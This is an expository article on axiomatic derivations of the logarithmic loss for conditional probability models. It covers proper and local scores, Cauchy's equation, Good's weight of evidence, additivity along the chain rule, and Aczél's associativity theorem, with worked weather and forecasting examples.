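# Why the logarithmic loss: axiomatic derivations for conditional probability models

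## Conditional models, scores, and what a derivation has to show

For each input x, a conditional probability model assigns a probability p(y|x) to every possible outcome y, and these probabilities sum to one. A weather service uses such a model when it turns this morning's pressure and humidity into chances of rain, snow and dry weather. A language model is another example, where the input is the text so far and the outcomes are the candidates for the next word or piece of a word. A conditional model does not describe how often each input occurs, and for many purposes it does not need to. Younes (2025), in *Introduction to Machine Learning*, motivates logistic regression, a standard classification model, on the ground that the best guess at a class requires only the probabilities of the classes given the input.

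Building or comparing such models requires a score for how well each one did. The usual score is the log-likelihood of the data, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the outcomes that occurred. Choosing the model with the largest log-likelihood is called maximum likelihood, which Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, describe as the most popular method of estimating probability distributions. The logarithm is one choice among infinitely many, but several theorems that start from quite different requirements all lead to it.

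### Losses, totals and the chain rule

A score is a number attached to a forecast once the outcome is known, and a loss is a score for which lower is better. Write q for a forecast (a full list of probabilities) and L(q, y) for the loss when y occurs. If the outcomes really follow a distribution p, the expected loss of the forecast q is

Σ p(y) L(q, y), summed over all outcomes y,

which is the average loss over a long run of repetitions. The log loss is

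L(q, y) = −log q(y).

The logarithmic loss is zero when the forecast gave the outcome probability 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.22 for a probability of 0.8 and 1.61 for a probability of 0.2.

For a data set of n inputs with their outcomes, the losses add up to

−log p(y₁|x₁) − … − log p(yₙ|xₙ) = −log [p(y₁|x₁) × … × p(yₙ|xₙ)].

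If the cases are independent given their inputs, the product in the brackets is the likelihood, which is the probability the model gave to the whole sequence of outcomes. The total log loss is therefore the negative log-likelihood, and a lower loss means a higher likelihood.

Products also arise inside a single case, through the chain rule of probability. The probability of two events together equals the probability of the first times that of the second given the first:

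p(a, b|x) = p(a|x) × p(b|x, a).

If rain on Saturday has probability 0.5, and rain on Sunday has probability 0.4 given rain on Saturday, then rain on both days has probability 0.2. The log losses of the two steps are 0.69 and 0.92, and their sum, 1.61, is the log loss of rain on both days. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, applies the same rule token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so minus its logarithm is the sum of log losses that developers minimise in training.

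Textbooks tend to justify the logarithm by convenience. *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) presents it as a common mathematical trick. A product of many small probabilities soon becomes too small for a computer to store, but the sum of their logarithms does not, and because the logarithm is an increasing function, the model that maximizes the product also maximizes the sum. This is correct, but it assumes that models should be judged by the product of their probabilities, and the convenience of the logarithm is no reason to accept that assumption.

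### Three observations and two verdicts

For example, suppose two models forecast the same three events. Model A assigned probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 to the outcomes that occurred, and Model B assigned them 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. Which model did better?

B scores higher if we add the probabilities (1.6 against 1.5), but A scores higher if we add their logarithms. The product of the probabilities is 0.125 for A and 0.096 for B, so the total log losses are 2.08 and 2.34. Comparing averages doesn't settle the question, because B has the higher arithmetic mean (0.533 against 0.5) and A has the higher geometric mean (0.5 against 0.458).

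The two scores rank the models differently because of the third observation. When the probabilities are added, B's shortfall of 0.3 there is no bigger than its gain on the first observation, so its gain on the second gives it the higher total. When the logarithms are added, only the ratios of the probabilities matter. B's gains are by factors of 1.6 and 1.2, which multiply to 1.92, but its shortfall is by a factor of 2.5, so B has the lower total.

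Whether a score should penalize one bad forecast so heavily is debatable. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) reports a standing criticism of the log loss, that it is unbounded and very sensitive to small changes in the forecast. A model that gave probability 0.99 to each of 999 observed outcomes and zero to the thousandth has an infinite total loss, the worst possible. Some may find this absurd and others fair, since an event the model ruled out did happen, but the choice of score needs a reason in either case.

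### Proper scores and local scores

A well-known reason for not adding probabilities is that the resulting score is not proper. Suppose a forecaster believes the probabilities p but may report any q. A score is proper if reporting p gives the best expected result, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The concern comes from meteorology, where, according to Waghmare and Ziegel, Brier proposed the quadratic score in 1950 to keep forecasters from improving their scores by reporting dishonestly. Waghmare and Ziegel treat scores as penalties, while Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat them as rewards. The two conventions differ only by a sign.

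Locality is a separate property. A score is local if it depends only on the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred, so two forecasts that give that outcome the same probability get the same score, however they divide the rest among the other outcomes.

The table applies both definitions to a question with three possible outcomes. It includes the linear loss, which amounts to adding probabilities, and the quadratic and spherical losses, the two most common alternatives to the log loss. S is the sum of the squared probabilities in the forecast. The forecaster's real probabilities are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the exaggerated report is (0.8, 0.15, 0.05). In the last two columns, the first outcome has occurred.

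| Loss | Formula | Expected, honest report | Expected, exaggerated report | Forecast (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | Forecast (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −q(y) | −0.460 | −0.530 | −0.600 | −0.600 |
| Log | −log q(y) | 0.898 | 1.003 | 0.511 | 0.511 |
| Quadratic | 1 − 2q(y) + S | 0.540 | 0.605 | 0.260 | 0.240 |
| Spherical | −q(y)/√S | −0.678 | −0.650 | −0.885 | −0.905 |

Under the linear loss the forecaster does better by exaggerating, so the linear loss is not proper, despite what Gneiting and Raftery call its "intuitive appeal". Under the other three, exaggerating increases the expected loss, because all three are strictly proper. The last two columns show which losses are local. The linear and log losses do not change when the remaining 0.4 moves between the outcomes that did not occur, so they are local. The quadratic and spherical losses do change, because they depend on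 S. With only two outcomes the distinction disappears, since the probability of one fixes the probability of the other. With more than two, the log loss is the only loss that is both local and proper, up to scale and an added constant.

The logarithm is what lets the training criterion split up along the chain rule. Aboulalaâ describes locality as the property that allows this, but the linear loss is also local and does not split. In the weekend example, the two steps have linear losses of −0.5 and −0.4, which add up to −0.9, while the weekend as a whole has a linear loss of −0.2.

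These definitions concern a single forecast, but a conditional model makes a separate forecast for every input. Waghmare and Ziegel give a theorem that connects the two cases. It states that a score is strictly proper exactly when, for any joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, only the true conditional probabilities minimize the expected loss, ignoring differences on a set of inputs with probability zero. Much of the theory can therefore leave the input x out of its formulas.

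Requiring propriety rules out the linear loss, but many strictly proper scores remain, and they can rank A and B differently. Gneiting and Raftery show that every bounded, strictly convex function of the forecast generates such a score. Suppose each of the three events has three possible outcomes, and B always divides its remaining probability equally between the two that did not occur. B's total quadratic loss is then 1.26. If A also divides its remainder equally, its total is 1.125 and A wins. If A instead places its whole remaining 0.5 on a single wrong outcome each time, its total is 1.5 and B wins. The spherical loss ranks them the same way as the quadratic loss in each case. The log loss ranks A ahead in both cases because it depends only on the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred.

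Propriety guarantees that the true probabilities score best in the long run, but it does not determine how two imperfect models rank. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores will therefore rank such models differently even with unlimited data, and they see no alternative to choosing the score to suit the application. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* concludes more firmly that the quadratic and spherical scores order forecasters poorly after the event compared with the logarithmic score. That conclusion assumes a view of what the right order is. People who think it matters how a forecaster spread probability over the outcomes that did not occur will not share that view.

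### What a characterisation theorem is

Another way to justify the log loss is to prove a characterisation theorem, which lists requirements that a score ought to meet and shows that only one family of scores meets them all, rather than comparing a few familiar scores. In *Axiomatic Characterizations of Information Measures*, Csiszár (2008) describes the same aim for entropy, which is the expected log loss of an honest forecast. The aim is to show that entropy is the unique function satisfying certain postulates, "preferably intuitively desirable ones". Checking that the log loss meets the requirements usually takes a line or two of algebra. Ruling out all other scores is harder, and it relies on assumptions that are easy to mistake for technicalities, such as the assumption that a higher probability for what happened never gives a worse score.

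The family that survives is seldom a single function. Typically it consists of all losses of the form

−c log q(y) + b, with c greater than zero,

and this is what "up to scale and an added constant" means. The scale c is a choice of unit. With logarithms to base 2 the losses are in bits, and the totals in the running example become 3 for A and 3.38 for B instead of 2.08 and 2.34. The constant b adds the same amount, 3b, to both totals. Neither changes the order of the models or the size of one gap relative to another. Waghmare and Ziegel go further and count two scores as equivalent even if the added term varies with the outcome. That is harmless for the same reason, since both models faced the same outcomes and the extra terms cancel.

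This freedom has limits. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. If A had forecast three events and B thirty, the constant b would no longer cancel. The scale c matters when the total is weighed against something else. *Simplicity and likelihood* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 2010) discusses criteria that subtract a penalty for a model's complexity from its log-likelihood. Doubling one of these terms without the other can change which model is chosen. Two conventions remove the freedom. Assigning probability one to what happens gives a loss of zero, which makes b zero, and assigning it probability one half gives a loss of one unit, which fixes c.

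A theorem of this kind moves the dispute from the score to the requirements, so it can persuade only people who accept them. Requiring that models be ranked by their likelihood would lead to the logarithm almost at once, but would convince nobody who already doubted the likelihood. Locality is more interesting because serious people disagree about it. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) concedes that the definition alone gives no reason to prefer local scores, but adds that it may seem unreasonable for anything except the probability of the actual outcome to count. Gneiting and Raftery report that atmospheric scientists have argued the opposite and proposed scores that are sensitive to distance. If the temperature turns out to be 21 degrees, a forecast concentrated on 20 was surely better than one concentrated on 5, even if both gave 21 the same small probability.

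Some conditions in these theorems are included only because the proof needs them. Gilboa and Schmeidler separate their axioms, which they defend as marks of sensible judgement, from what they call richness conditions, which they assume so that the proof has enough different data sets and theories. This separation is worth making for any derivation, since the result can depend as much on a richness condition as on an axiom.

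Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, attached little importance to deriving entropy from axioms. Csiszár quotes his view that the axioms were "in no way necessary for the theory" and lent it only a certain plausibility, and that the real justification for entropy lay in its uses. Csiszár largely agrees, but he sees one solid benefit in axiomatic work, which is that it proves no other measures have certain desirable properties. That benefit is considerable for the log loss, because someone who wants a bounded score, for example, can find out exactly which requirement they must give up.

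### A score, a total and a ranking

Theorems that end in a logarithm characterise different things. Some concern the score for one outcome, L(q, y). Requiring this score to be additive along the chain rule leads to Cauchy's equation, g(u + v) = g(u) + g(v). Others concern the total over a data set, a single number computed from the list of probabilities that a model gave to the observed outcomes. A ranking contains less information than either the score or the total. For each data set, it orders the models from best to worst without assigning them numbers.

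Gilboa and Schmeidler start by assuming only that a person can rank theories by plausibility given any collection of observations. They then place conditions on how these rankings must fit together as the observations change, and derive numerical scores that add up over the observations. The scores can be read as logarithms of probabilities, but Gilboa and Schmeidler note that if the theories already come with their own probabilities, a further assumption is needed for the scores to match the logarithms of those probabilities.

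Getting from one of these objects to another takes an extra step. A score for single outcomes gives a total only with a rule for combining scores, and addition is not the only possible rule. A cautious user might judge each model by its worst forecast, which also puts A ahead in the running example, with a largest log loss of 0.69 against B's 1.61. Going from a total to a ranking loses information. The product of the probabilities, their geometric mean and the sum of their logarithms are different totals, but they rank every pair of models identically, so a theorem that establishes only the ranking cannot determine which one to use. A derivation reaches the logarithm itself only by adding the linearity step, the assumption that scores combine by plain sums or averages.

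## Scores that add along the chain rule

By the chain rule, the log loss for a wet weekend is the loss for rain on Saturday plus the loss for rain on Sunday given rain on Saturday. Conversely, if a local loss always adds up in this way, and a higher probability for what happened never gives a worse score, then it must be the log loss, up to a scale factor.

### Good's proposal

The British statistician I. J. Good proposed the log loss in *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992), a paper that grew out of a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951. In it, Good suggests a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates and mentions a connection with information theory. McCutcheon (2019), in *In favor of logarithmic scoring*, cites the paper as the source of the logarithmic rule.

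Good had already worked with sums of logarithms as a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park. His later survey, *Weight of Evidence*, describes how Alan Turing measured evidence in 1941 by the factor by which it multiplies the odds on a hypothesis. Good calls the logarithm of this factor the weight of evidence. Turing's unit was the deciban, which is ten times the logarithm to base 10. Suppose a die is either fair or loaded so that it lands on six a third of the time. Each six doubles the odds that it is loaded, and every other throw multiplies them by 4/5. A six therefore counts for about 3 decibans and any other throw for about −1. Three sixes and two other throws add up to about 7 decibans, multiplying the odds by about five.

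The survey also gives a derivation Good liked for the weight of evidence. The weight should depend only on the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true and its probability if the hypothesis is false. The final probability of the hypothesis should depend only on the weight and the initial probability. Good deduces from these two demands that the weight is a monotonic function of the ratio of the two probabilities of the evidence, and adds that "of course" it should be an increasing one. Good then asks for additivity, meaning that the weight of two pieces of evidence together should be the weight of one plus the weight of the other given the first. The logarithm of the ratio meets this demand, and Good states that it is unique up to a constant factor.

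Additivity alone would allow other measures, so the earlier demands are also needed. For example, increases in a hypothesis's probability also add. Going from 1/2 to 3/4 and then from 3/4 to 1 gives a total increase of 1/2. Good rejects this measure because it counts the two steps equally, although the support they represent seems entirely different.

In 1966 Good published a short derivation of the measure of information, which later writers cite for the axiomatic route to the logarithm. The statistician José Bernardo cited it in his comment on Zellner's *Optimal Information Processing and Bayes's Theorem* (1988), which used an average log-likelihood to measure the information that data carry about an unknown parameter. Bernardo objected that axioms for information, such as Good's, lead to logarithms of probabilities, not of likelihoods, and asked "information about what?" His objection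 concerns likelihoods viewed as functions of a parameter, which need not sum to one over the parameter's possible values. It does not affect the log-likelihood as a score for a model, because that score is the logarithm of a probability the model gave to the observed outcomes.

### From addition to the logarithm

Write a local loss as f(p), where p is the probability given to what happened. Whether a loss ought to be local is a separate question. Suppose a forecaster gives a first event probability p and a second event, given the first, probability q, and both events happen. Scoring the forecasts one after the other gives f(p) + f(q). By the chain rule the forecaster gave the two events together probability pq, so scoring them at once gives f(pq). Additivity requires

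f(pq) = f(p) + f(q) for all probabilities p and q above zero.

*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) illustrates the property with two forecasters. One forecasts two independent events separately, and the other forecasts the single event that both happen, giving it the product of the first forecaster's probabilities. Under the log score, they get the same total. The example assumes independence, but this doesn't matter for a local loss. Two independent events can have any probabilities p and q, so additivity over independent questions is enough to give the full equation.

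To solve it, write each probability as p = exp(−u). The number u is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. Multiplying two probabilities adds their values of u, so if g(u) stands for f(exp(−u)), the requirement becomes

g(u + v) = g(u) + g(v) for all u and v from zero upwards.

This is Cauchy's equation, and its solution takes five steps.

1. Put u = v = 0. Then g(0) = 2g(0), so g(0) = 0. In terms of the loss, f(1) = 0, so a forecaster who was certain of what happened loses nothing.
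2. Add u to itself n times. Then g(nu) = n g(u) for every whole number n.
3. Apply step 2 to u/n in place of u. Then g(u) = n g(u/n), so g(u/n) = g(u)/n. Together with step 2 this gives g(m/n) = (m/n) g(1) for every fraction m/n. With c as a name for g(1), g(r) = cr whenever r is a fraction.
4. Now let u be any number, such as the square root of 2, which is not a fraction. By monotonicity the loss never falls as the probability of what happened gets smaller, so g never falls as u grows. If r is a fraction below u and s a fraction above it, then cr ≤ g(u) ≤ cs. For the square root of 2, the fractions 1.414 and 1.415 already confine g(u) to the range from 1.414c to 1.415c. As r and s close in on u, both bounds approach cu, so g(u) = cu.
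5. Since u = −log p, it follows that f(p) = −c log p.

Monotonicity also rules out a negative c. Setting c = 0 is consistent with every step, but it gives every forecast a loss of zero, so we must also assume that at least one forecast has a nonzero loss.

Additivity forces b = 0 in the general family −c log q + b, because two questions would contribute 2b if scored separately but only b if scored together. *Entropy-Regularized Inference* (2025) allows a constant by requiring s(rt) = s(r) + s(t) + C, for a score s where higher is better. This changes little, because s + C then satisfies the equation without a constant, so s is a logarithm minus C.

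The equation also implies that the loss is infinite if an event given probability zero occurs. If f(0) were finite, then f(0) = f(0 × 1/2) = f(0) + f(1/2), which is impossible when f(1/2) is positive. A bounded local loss therefore cannot be additive.

A guessing game in McCutcheon shows that the log losses add up to the same total whichever questions the guesser asks to find the answer. Someone thinks of a number from 1 to 1,024, and the guesser, who considers them all equally likely, asks yes-or-no questions. The log loss for the right number is 10 bits. If each question halves the range, the guesser needs ten questions and the loss is 1 bit per answer. The guesser might instead start by asking whether the number is greater than 256. A "no" had probability 1/4, so the loss is 2 bits, and finding the number among the remaining 256 adds 8 bits, for a total of 10. A "yes" had probability 3/4,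 so the loss is only 0.415 bits, but finding the number among the remaining 768 adds 9.585 bits, which again makes 10.

### Why monotonicity is needed

Nobody would want a loss that isn't monotone, but the proof also needs monotonicity because its first three steps, which use only addition, do not determine the loss at every probability. Given the loss for a probability of 1/2, addition gives the loss for 1/4, 1/8 and so on. It does not determine the loss for 1/3, because no positive integer power of 3 equals a power of 2.

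A loss can add along the chain rule and still be useless. For a probability written as a fraction m/n, let f(m/n) be the number of prime factors of n minus the number of prime factors of m, counted with repetition. If the event happens, a forecast of 7/8 has a loss of 3 − 1 = 2, because 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 has three prime factors and 7 has one, while a forecast of 1/2 has a loss of only 1.

The losses add because multiplying two numbers combines their prime factors. For example, the losses for 1/2 and 7/8 are 1 and 2, and the loss for their product, 7/16, is 4 − 1 = 3. Cancelling a common factor removes the same number of primes from the top and bottom, so the loss does not depend on how we write the fraction. The table compares this loss with the log loss in bits.

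| Probability given to what happened | Prime-factor loss | Log loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 1 | 2.32 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3/5 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 4/5 | −1 | 0.32 |
| 7/8 | 2 | 0.19 |
| 1023/1024 | 7 | 0.001 |

In the earlier example of three events, the prime-factor losses add up to 3 for Model A, which gave the events probabilities of 0.5 each, and to 0 for Model B, which gave them 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. B therefore scores better, although A has the higher likelihood. The rule also isn't proper, because someone who thinks an event has probability 1/2 expects a loss of 1 from reporting 1/2 but a loss of 0 from reporting 4/5.

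The prime-factor loss covers only fractions, but every forecast written with a finite number of digits is a fraction. Solutions with the same structure also exist on the whole range of real numbers. The logarithm of a whole number is the sum of the logarithms of its prime factors, so the log loss counts log 2 for every factor of 2 in the denominator, log 3 for every factor of 3, and so on, whereas the prime-factor loss counts 1 for each. Additivity allows both because the logarithms of different primes are independent: a sum of integer multiples of them is zero only when every coefficient is zero.

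We can enlarge this set of logarithms to a Hamel basis, a set of real numbers such that every real number is a finite sum of rational multiples of its members in exactly one way. We can choose any values for g on the basis and extend g to all other numbers by addition. The result always satisfies Cauchy's equation, but it is a multiple of u only if the chosen values are all proportional to the basis members. Any other solution takes arbitrarily large positive and negative values in every interval. The existence of a Hamel basis depends on the axiom of choice, and nobody can write one out in full. The prime-factor rule doesn't need this axiom and is easy to apply.

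Monotonicity excludes all of these because it relates the losses of probabilities that addition leaves unrelated. For example, the twelfth power of 1/3 is 1/531,441, which lies between the nineteenth power of 1/2 (1/524,288) and the twentieth (1/1,048,576). If smaller probabilities never have smaller losses, then twelve times the loss for 1/3 lies between nineteen and twenty times the loss for 1/2. The loss for 1/3 is therefore between 1.58 and 1.67 times the loss for 1/2. Higher powers narrow this range to a single value, the base-2 logarithm of 3, which is about 1.585.

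A condition that looks much weaker is enough. Suppose we require only that losses are never negative. Since f(1) = 0 follows from addition, this means that no forecast does better than certainty in what happened. Now take two probabilities p and q with p smaller than q. Their ratio p/q is also a probability, and p = q × (p/q), so

f(p) = f(q) + f(p/q) ≥ f(q).

Monotonicity means that a smaller probability never has a smaller loss. The prime-factor rule violates this by giving 1/2 a smaller loss than 7/8. Since 1/2 = 7/8 × 4/7 and losses add along the chain rule, the rule must give 4/7 a negative loss.

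Propriety can replace monotonicity too. If two forecasters believe the probability of a yes answer is p and q respectively, then under a proper loss each expects to lose no more with their own report than with the other's. Adding these two inequalities shows that f(p) − f(1 − p) never rises as p rises. Because f is additive, we can extend it consistently to all positive numbers by setting f(a/b) = f(a) − f(b). The difference f(p) − f(1 − p) is then the value of f at the odds, p/(1 − p). The odds rise with p and take every positive value, so f never rises as its argument increases. Even without assuming monotonicity, a local loss that is additive, proper and not zero throughout must therefore be the log loss.

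*Entropy-Regularized Inference* uses the same three ingredients, but its proof infers too much from propriety. The proof begins with two outcomes, where propriety gives the condition p s′(p) = (1 − p) s′(1 − p), and concludes from this condition alone that s is a logarithm. But the condition only requires t s′(t) to have the same value at t and at 1 − t. The quadratic score −(1 − t)² also meets it, since t s′(t) is then 2t(1 − t). The theorem is still correct, because additivity and continuity lead to the logarithm without this step.

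### Two models with the same inputs

Additivity has a practical consequence for conditional models. Suppose a full model describes the inputs as well as the outcomes, so that it gives a probability p(x) to each input and p(y|x) to each outcome given the input. The chain rule splits its log loss in two:

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y|x).

If two models share the same distribution of inputs, the term −log p(x) is the same for both, so the difference between their losses on the full data equals the difference between their conditional losses.

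Other losses do not allow this. Suppose the input is a cloudy or clear morning and the outcome is rain or no rain. Model F gives rain a probability of 0.8 after a cloudy morning and 0.1 after a clear one. Model G gives it 0.6 and 0.5. The morning is cloudy and it rains, so F made the better forecast because it gave rain the higher probability. Both models give a cloudy morning the same probability, and the table shows what happens when that probability changes.

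| Loss for the joint outcome "cloudy, then rain" | Model F | Model G | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, cloudy mornings 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.655 | F |
| Quadratic, cloudy mornings 0.2 | 1.232 | 1.101 | G |
| Log, cloudy mornings 0.5 | 0.916 | 1.204 | F |
| Log, cloudy mornings 0.2 | 1.833 | 2.120 | F |

Under the log loss, F leads by log(0.8/0.6) ≈ 0.288 in both cases. Under the quadratic loss, the winner depends on a number the two models agree on. The quadratic loss for the joint outcome includes the squares of all four joint probabilities, so it also depends on what each model would have forecast after a clear morning. F's confident forecast for clear mornings counts against it, and more so when clear mornings are common.

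Someone using the quadratic loss can avoid this by scoring only the conditional forecasts, and F then scores clearly better. But this requires an extra decision about what to score, which the log loss makes unnecessary. Even with the log loss, the input term drops out only if the models share it. When the same parameters govern both the inputs and the outcomes, the values that minimize the joint loss may not minimize the conditional loss.

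### Two cities and three forecasters

McCutcheon gives an example in which the ranking of two forecasters depends on how the questions are grouped. The questions are whether it will rain in New York and whether it will rain in Tokyo, and everyone treats them as independent. Forecaster C gives rain a probability of 1/2 in each city. Forecaster D gives it 1/3 in New York and 4/5 in Tokyo. It rains in both cities.

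For a question with two answers, McCutcheon uses the square of the shortfall. This is half the quadratic loss defined in the earlier comparison of scores, but the halving doesn't affect who wins. Adding the losses city by city gives C a total of (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 0.5 and D a total of (2/3)² + (1/5)² = 109/225, or about 0.484, so D wins.

We can also treat the weather in the two cities as one question with four possible answers. C gives each answer a probability of 1/4 and has a quadratic loss of (3/4)² + 3 × (1/4)² = 0.75. D gives 4/15 to rain in both cities, 1/15 to rain in New York only, 8/15 to rain in Tokyo only and 2/15 to rain in neither. Its loss is (11/15)² + (1/15)² + (8/15)² + (2/15)² = 190/225, or about 0.844, so C now has the lower loss. The forecasts and the weather are the same as before, but D's 8/15 on the wrong combination now enters the calculation directly.

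The log loss gives the same totals whether the cities are scored separately or jointly. City by city, C's loss is 0.693 + 0.693 = 1.386 and D's is 1.099 + 0.223 = 1.322. Scored jointly, their losses are −log(1/4) = 1.386 and −log(4/15) = 1.322. D has the lower loss in both cases because 4/15 is more than 1/4.

The order of the questions can also matter. Instead of asking about each city, we could first ask whether the two cities will have the same weather, and then ask about New York. For this case, McCutcheon introduces another forecaster, E, who gives rain a probability of 0.50 in New York and 0.52 in Tokyo.

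| Scoring procedure | C | D | E | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, city by city | 0.500 | 0.484 | 0.480 | E |
| Quadratic, same weather first, then New York | 0.500 | 0.471 | 0.480 | D |
| Quadratic, both cities at once | 0.750 | 0.844 | 0.730 | E |
| Log, by any of these procedures | 1.386 | 1.322 | 1.347 | D |

The three quadratic procedures rank the forecasters differently, so the choice of procedure partly determines which forecaster appears to have done better. A supporter of the quadratic loss can fairly reply that, in a contest, the organisers need only choose one procedure in advance and keep to it, because each is strictly proper and so gives forecasters no reason to be dishonest. This reply is stronger if people want to know about the two cities, and less satisfactory if they want to know which forecaster did better.

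### Sequences of forecasts

The problem in the two-city example is general. Smith and Bickel (2020), in *Additive Scoring Rules for Discrete Sample Spaces*, studied how to evaluate whole sequences of forecasts. In practice, people rank forecasters by their cumulative or average score over the separate questions, but they could instead score the joint distribution that the separate forecasts imply. Smith and Bickel show that under some commonly used rules these two methods can rank the forecasters differently. The ranking then depends partly on the evaluation procedure, not only on the information in the forecasts and the outcome.

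To remedy this, they look for strictly proper scores whose value for a joint distribution is the sum of the scores for its marginal and conditional parts. They give methods for constructing such scores, so this weaker form of additivity leaves some choice of score. They also prove that only the logarithmic score is "strongly additive".

Few losses give the same total however we split up a question. Suppose the possible outcomes are rain, snow and dry weather. We can first ask whether it will rain. If it does, there is nothing left to ask, so the loss for rain is the loss on that yes-or-no question, which depends only on the probability of rain. This strict form of additivity therefore implies locality, which need not be assumed separately. We can also first ask whether the day will be dry and, if it is not, whether there will be rain or snow. Let p be the probability that the day is not dry,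 q the probability of rain given that it is not dry, and f the loss as a function of the probability given to what happens. If f is the same function for every outcome, the two ways of reaching rain give f(pq) = f(p) + f(q). Propriety makes f monotonic, so f must be logarithmic.

This argument requires losses to add over related questions, not just independent ones. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, an introduction to scoring based on football prediction tournaments at the University of York, calls the log score the only one that "respects conditional probability", which MacKay explains as giving the same result for independent events whether we score them separately or together. Without locality, other losses can do that too. One is the log loss plus half the entropy of the forecast, which is neither local nor proper. Entropies of independent forecasts add, so this loss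 adds over independent questions. It fails to add when the questions are related, because the entropy of a joint forecast averages over every possible answer to the first question, while step-by-step scoring uses only the answer that occurred.

Additivity saves a lot of work when there are many possible joint outcomes. McCutcheon considers a knockout tournament with 64 players. Its 63 matches can turn out in 2⁶³ ways, or about nine billion billion, too many to write down a probability for each. Even the most likely outcome may have a probability of only about 2⁻³⁰, or one in a billion.

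Before each round of a 63-match tournament, a forecaster gives probabilities for the matches in that round, knowing who has won so far. McCutcheon assumes for simplicity that matches within a round are independent once the earlier results are known. The log losses for the 63 matches then add up to exactly the log loss for the complete outcome. A forecaster who gave every winner a probability of 0.7 has a total loss of 63 × 0.357, or about 22.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.7 in ten billion for the complete outcome.

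The quadratic loss for the complete outcome depends on the probabilities of all 2⁶³ possibilities, and McCutcheon concludes that such losses tend to become impossible to compute in practice. This is somewhat too strong for the tournament. If the forecast for a match depends only on who is playing, a computer can easily build up the sum of the squared probabilities round by round from the 2,016 possible pairings. The forecaster would still have to supply probabilities for 1,953 matches that nobody played. If forecasts may depend on the whole history of the tournament, this shortcut no longer works, but the log loss still needs only the forecasts for the 63 matches that took place.

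## Totals that do not depend on how the data are grouped

The derivation from the chain rule assumes that we combine two losses by adding them. Suppose we instead require only that some fixed operation combines two totals into one, and that the result is the same however we group the observations. The operation is then equivalent to addition after a change of scale, so the log loss is one of many scores that meet the requirement. We need a further assumption about averages to choose among them.

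### The grouping requirement

Suppose a weather service has a model's total score for each of January, February and March, and wants a total for the quarter. Write x ∘ y for the result of combining totals x and y. One clerk combines January with February and then brings in March. Another combines February with March and then brings in January. The forecasts and the weather are the same, so the clerks should get the same figure:

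(x ∘ y) ∘ z = x ∘ (y ∘ z).

An operation with this property is associative. Addition and multiplication are associative, and so is √(x² + y²), which gives the long side of a right-angled triangle from the two short ones. Averaging two totals is not associative. Model B in the running example gave the three observed outcomes probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, so its log losses were 0.22, 0.51 and 1.61. Averaging the first two and then averaging the result with the third gives 0.99, but starting with the last two gives 0.64. The results differ because the average of two losses gets the same weight as the single remaining loss.

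### Aczél's theorem

The mathematician János Aczél solved this equation for a large class of operations. The result, which Aczél (1948), in *Sur les opérations définies pour nombres réels*, published, concerns values that fill an interval with at least one end open, such as all losses from zero upwards. As Marichal (1998), in *On the Associativity Functional Equation*, states it, an operation on such an interval is continuous, associative and strictly increasing in both x and y exactly when

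x ∘ y = φ⁻¹(φ(x) + φ(y))

for some continuous and strictly monotonic function φ. In other words, we can move both values to a new axis, add them there and move the result back. For √(x² + y²) the new axis is x², and for the multiplication of positive numbers it is log x. The operation determines φ up to a constant factor. Nothing in the assumptions requires x ∘ y to equal y ∘ x, but this follows, because the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter.

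In *Aczélian n-ary semigroups*, Couceiro and Marichal (2011) prove a version for operations that combine any fixed number of values at once. With two values, the proof amounts to choosing a unit and counting how many units each value is worth.

1. At most one value is unchanged when combined with itself. If d ∘ d = d and e ∘ e = e, then d ∘ e = (d ∘ d) ∘ e = d ∘ (d ∘ e). Since the operation is strictly increasing, we can cancel the first d and get e = d ∘ e. The mirror-image argument gives d = d ∘ e, so d and e are equal. Any other value c can therefore serve as the unit. Suppose that c ∘ c is larger than c; the opposite case works in the same way.
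2. Combining any x with c gives something larger than x. This is because x ∘ c is less than x ∘ (c ∘ c) = (x ∘ c) ∘ c, and we can cancel the last c. Combining x with c again and again therefore gives a rising sequence. If it had a limit L inside the interval, continuity would give L ∘ c = L, which is impossible. The sequence must pass every value in the interval.
3. Now count how many copies of c it takes to exceed k copies of x. If the answer is p, then x is worth about p/k units, and φ(x) is the limit of this ratio as k grows. With √(x² + y²) and a unit of 1, k copies of 3 combine to 3√k and p copies of 1 combine to √p. It takes about 9k units to match k copies of 3, so φ(3) = 9. When x is so small that combining it with other values lowers them, we first combine its k copies with enough copies of c and subtract these from the count.
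4. Suppose that k copies of x are worth between p and p + 1 units, and k copies of y between r and r + 1. Then k copies of x ∘ y are worth between p + r and p + r + 2 units. Dividing by k and letting k grow gives φ(x ∘ y) = φ(x) + φ(y). This step rearranges a string of alternating x's and y's, which is legitimate even if order might matter. If x ∘ y is no larger than y ∘ x, moving every x to the front can only lower the result and moving every x to the back can only raise it, and both rearrangements stay within the same bounds.
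5. By construction φ never falls as x rises. Continuity of the operation rules out jumps and flat stretches in φ, so φ has an inverse, and the formula follows.

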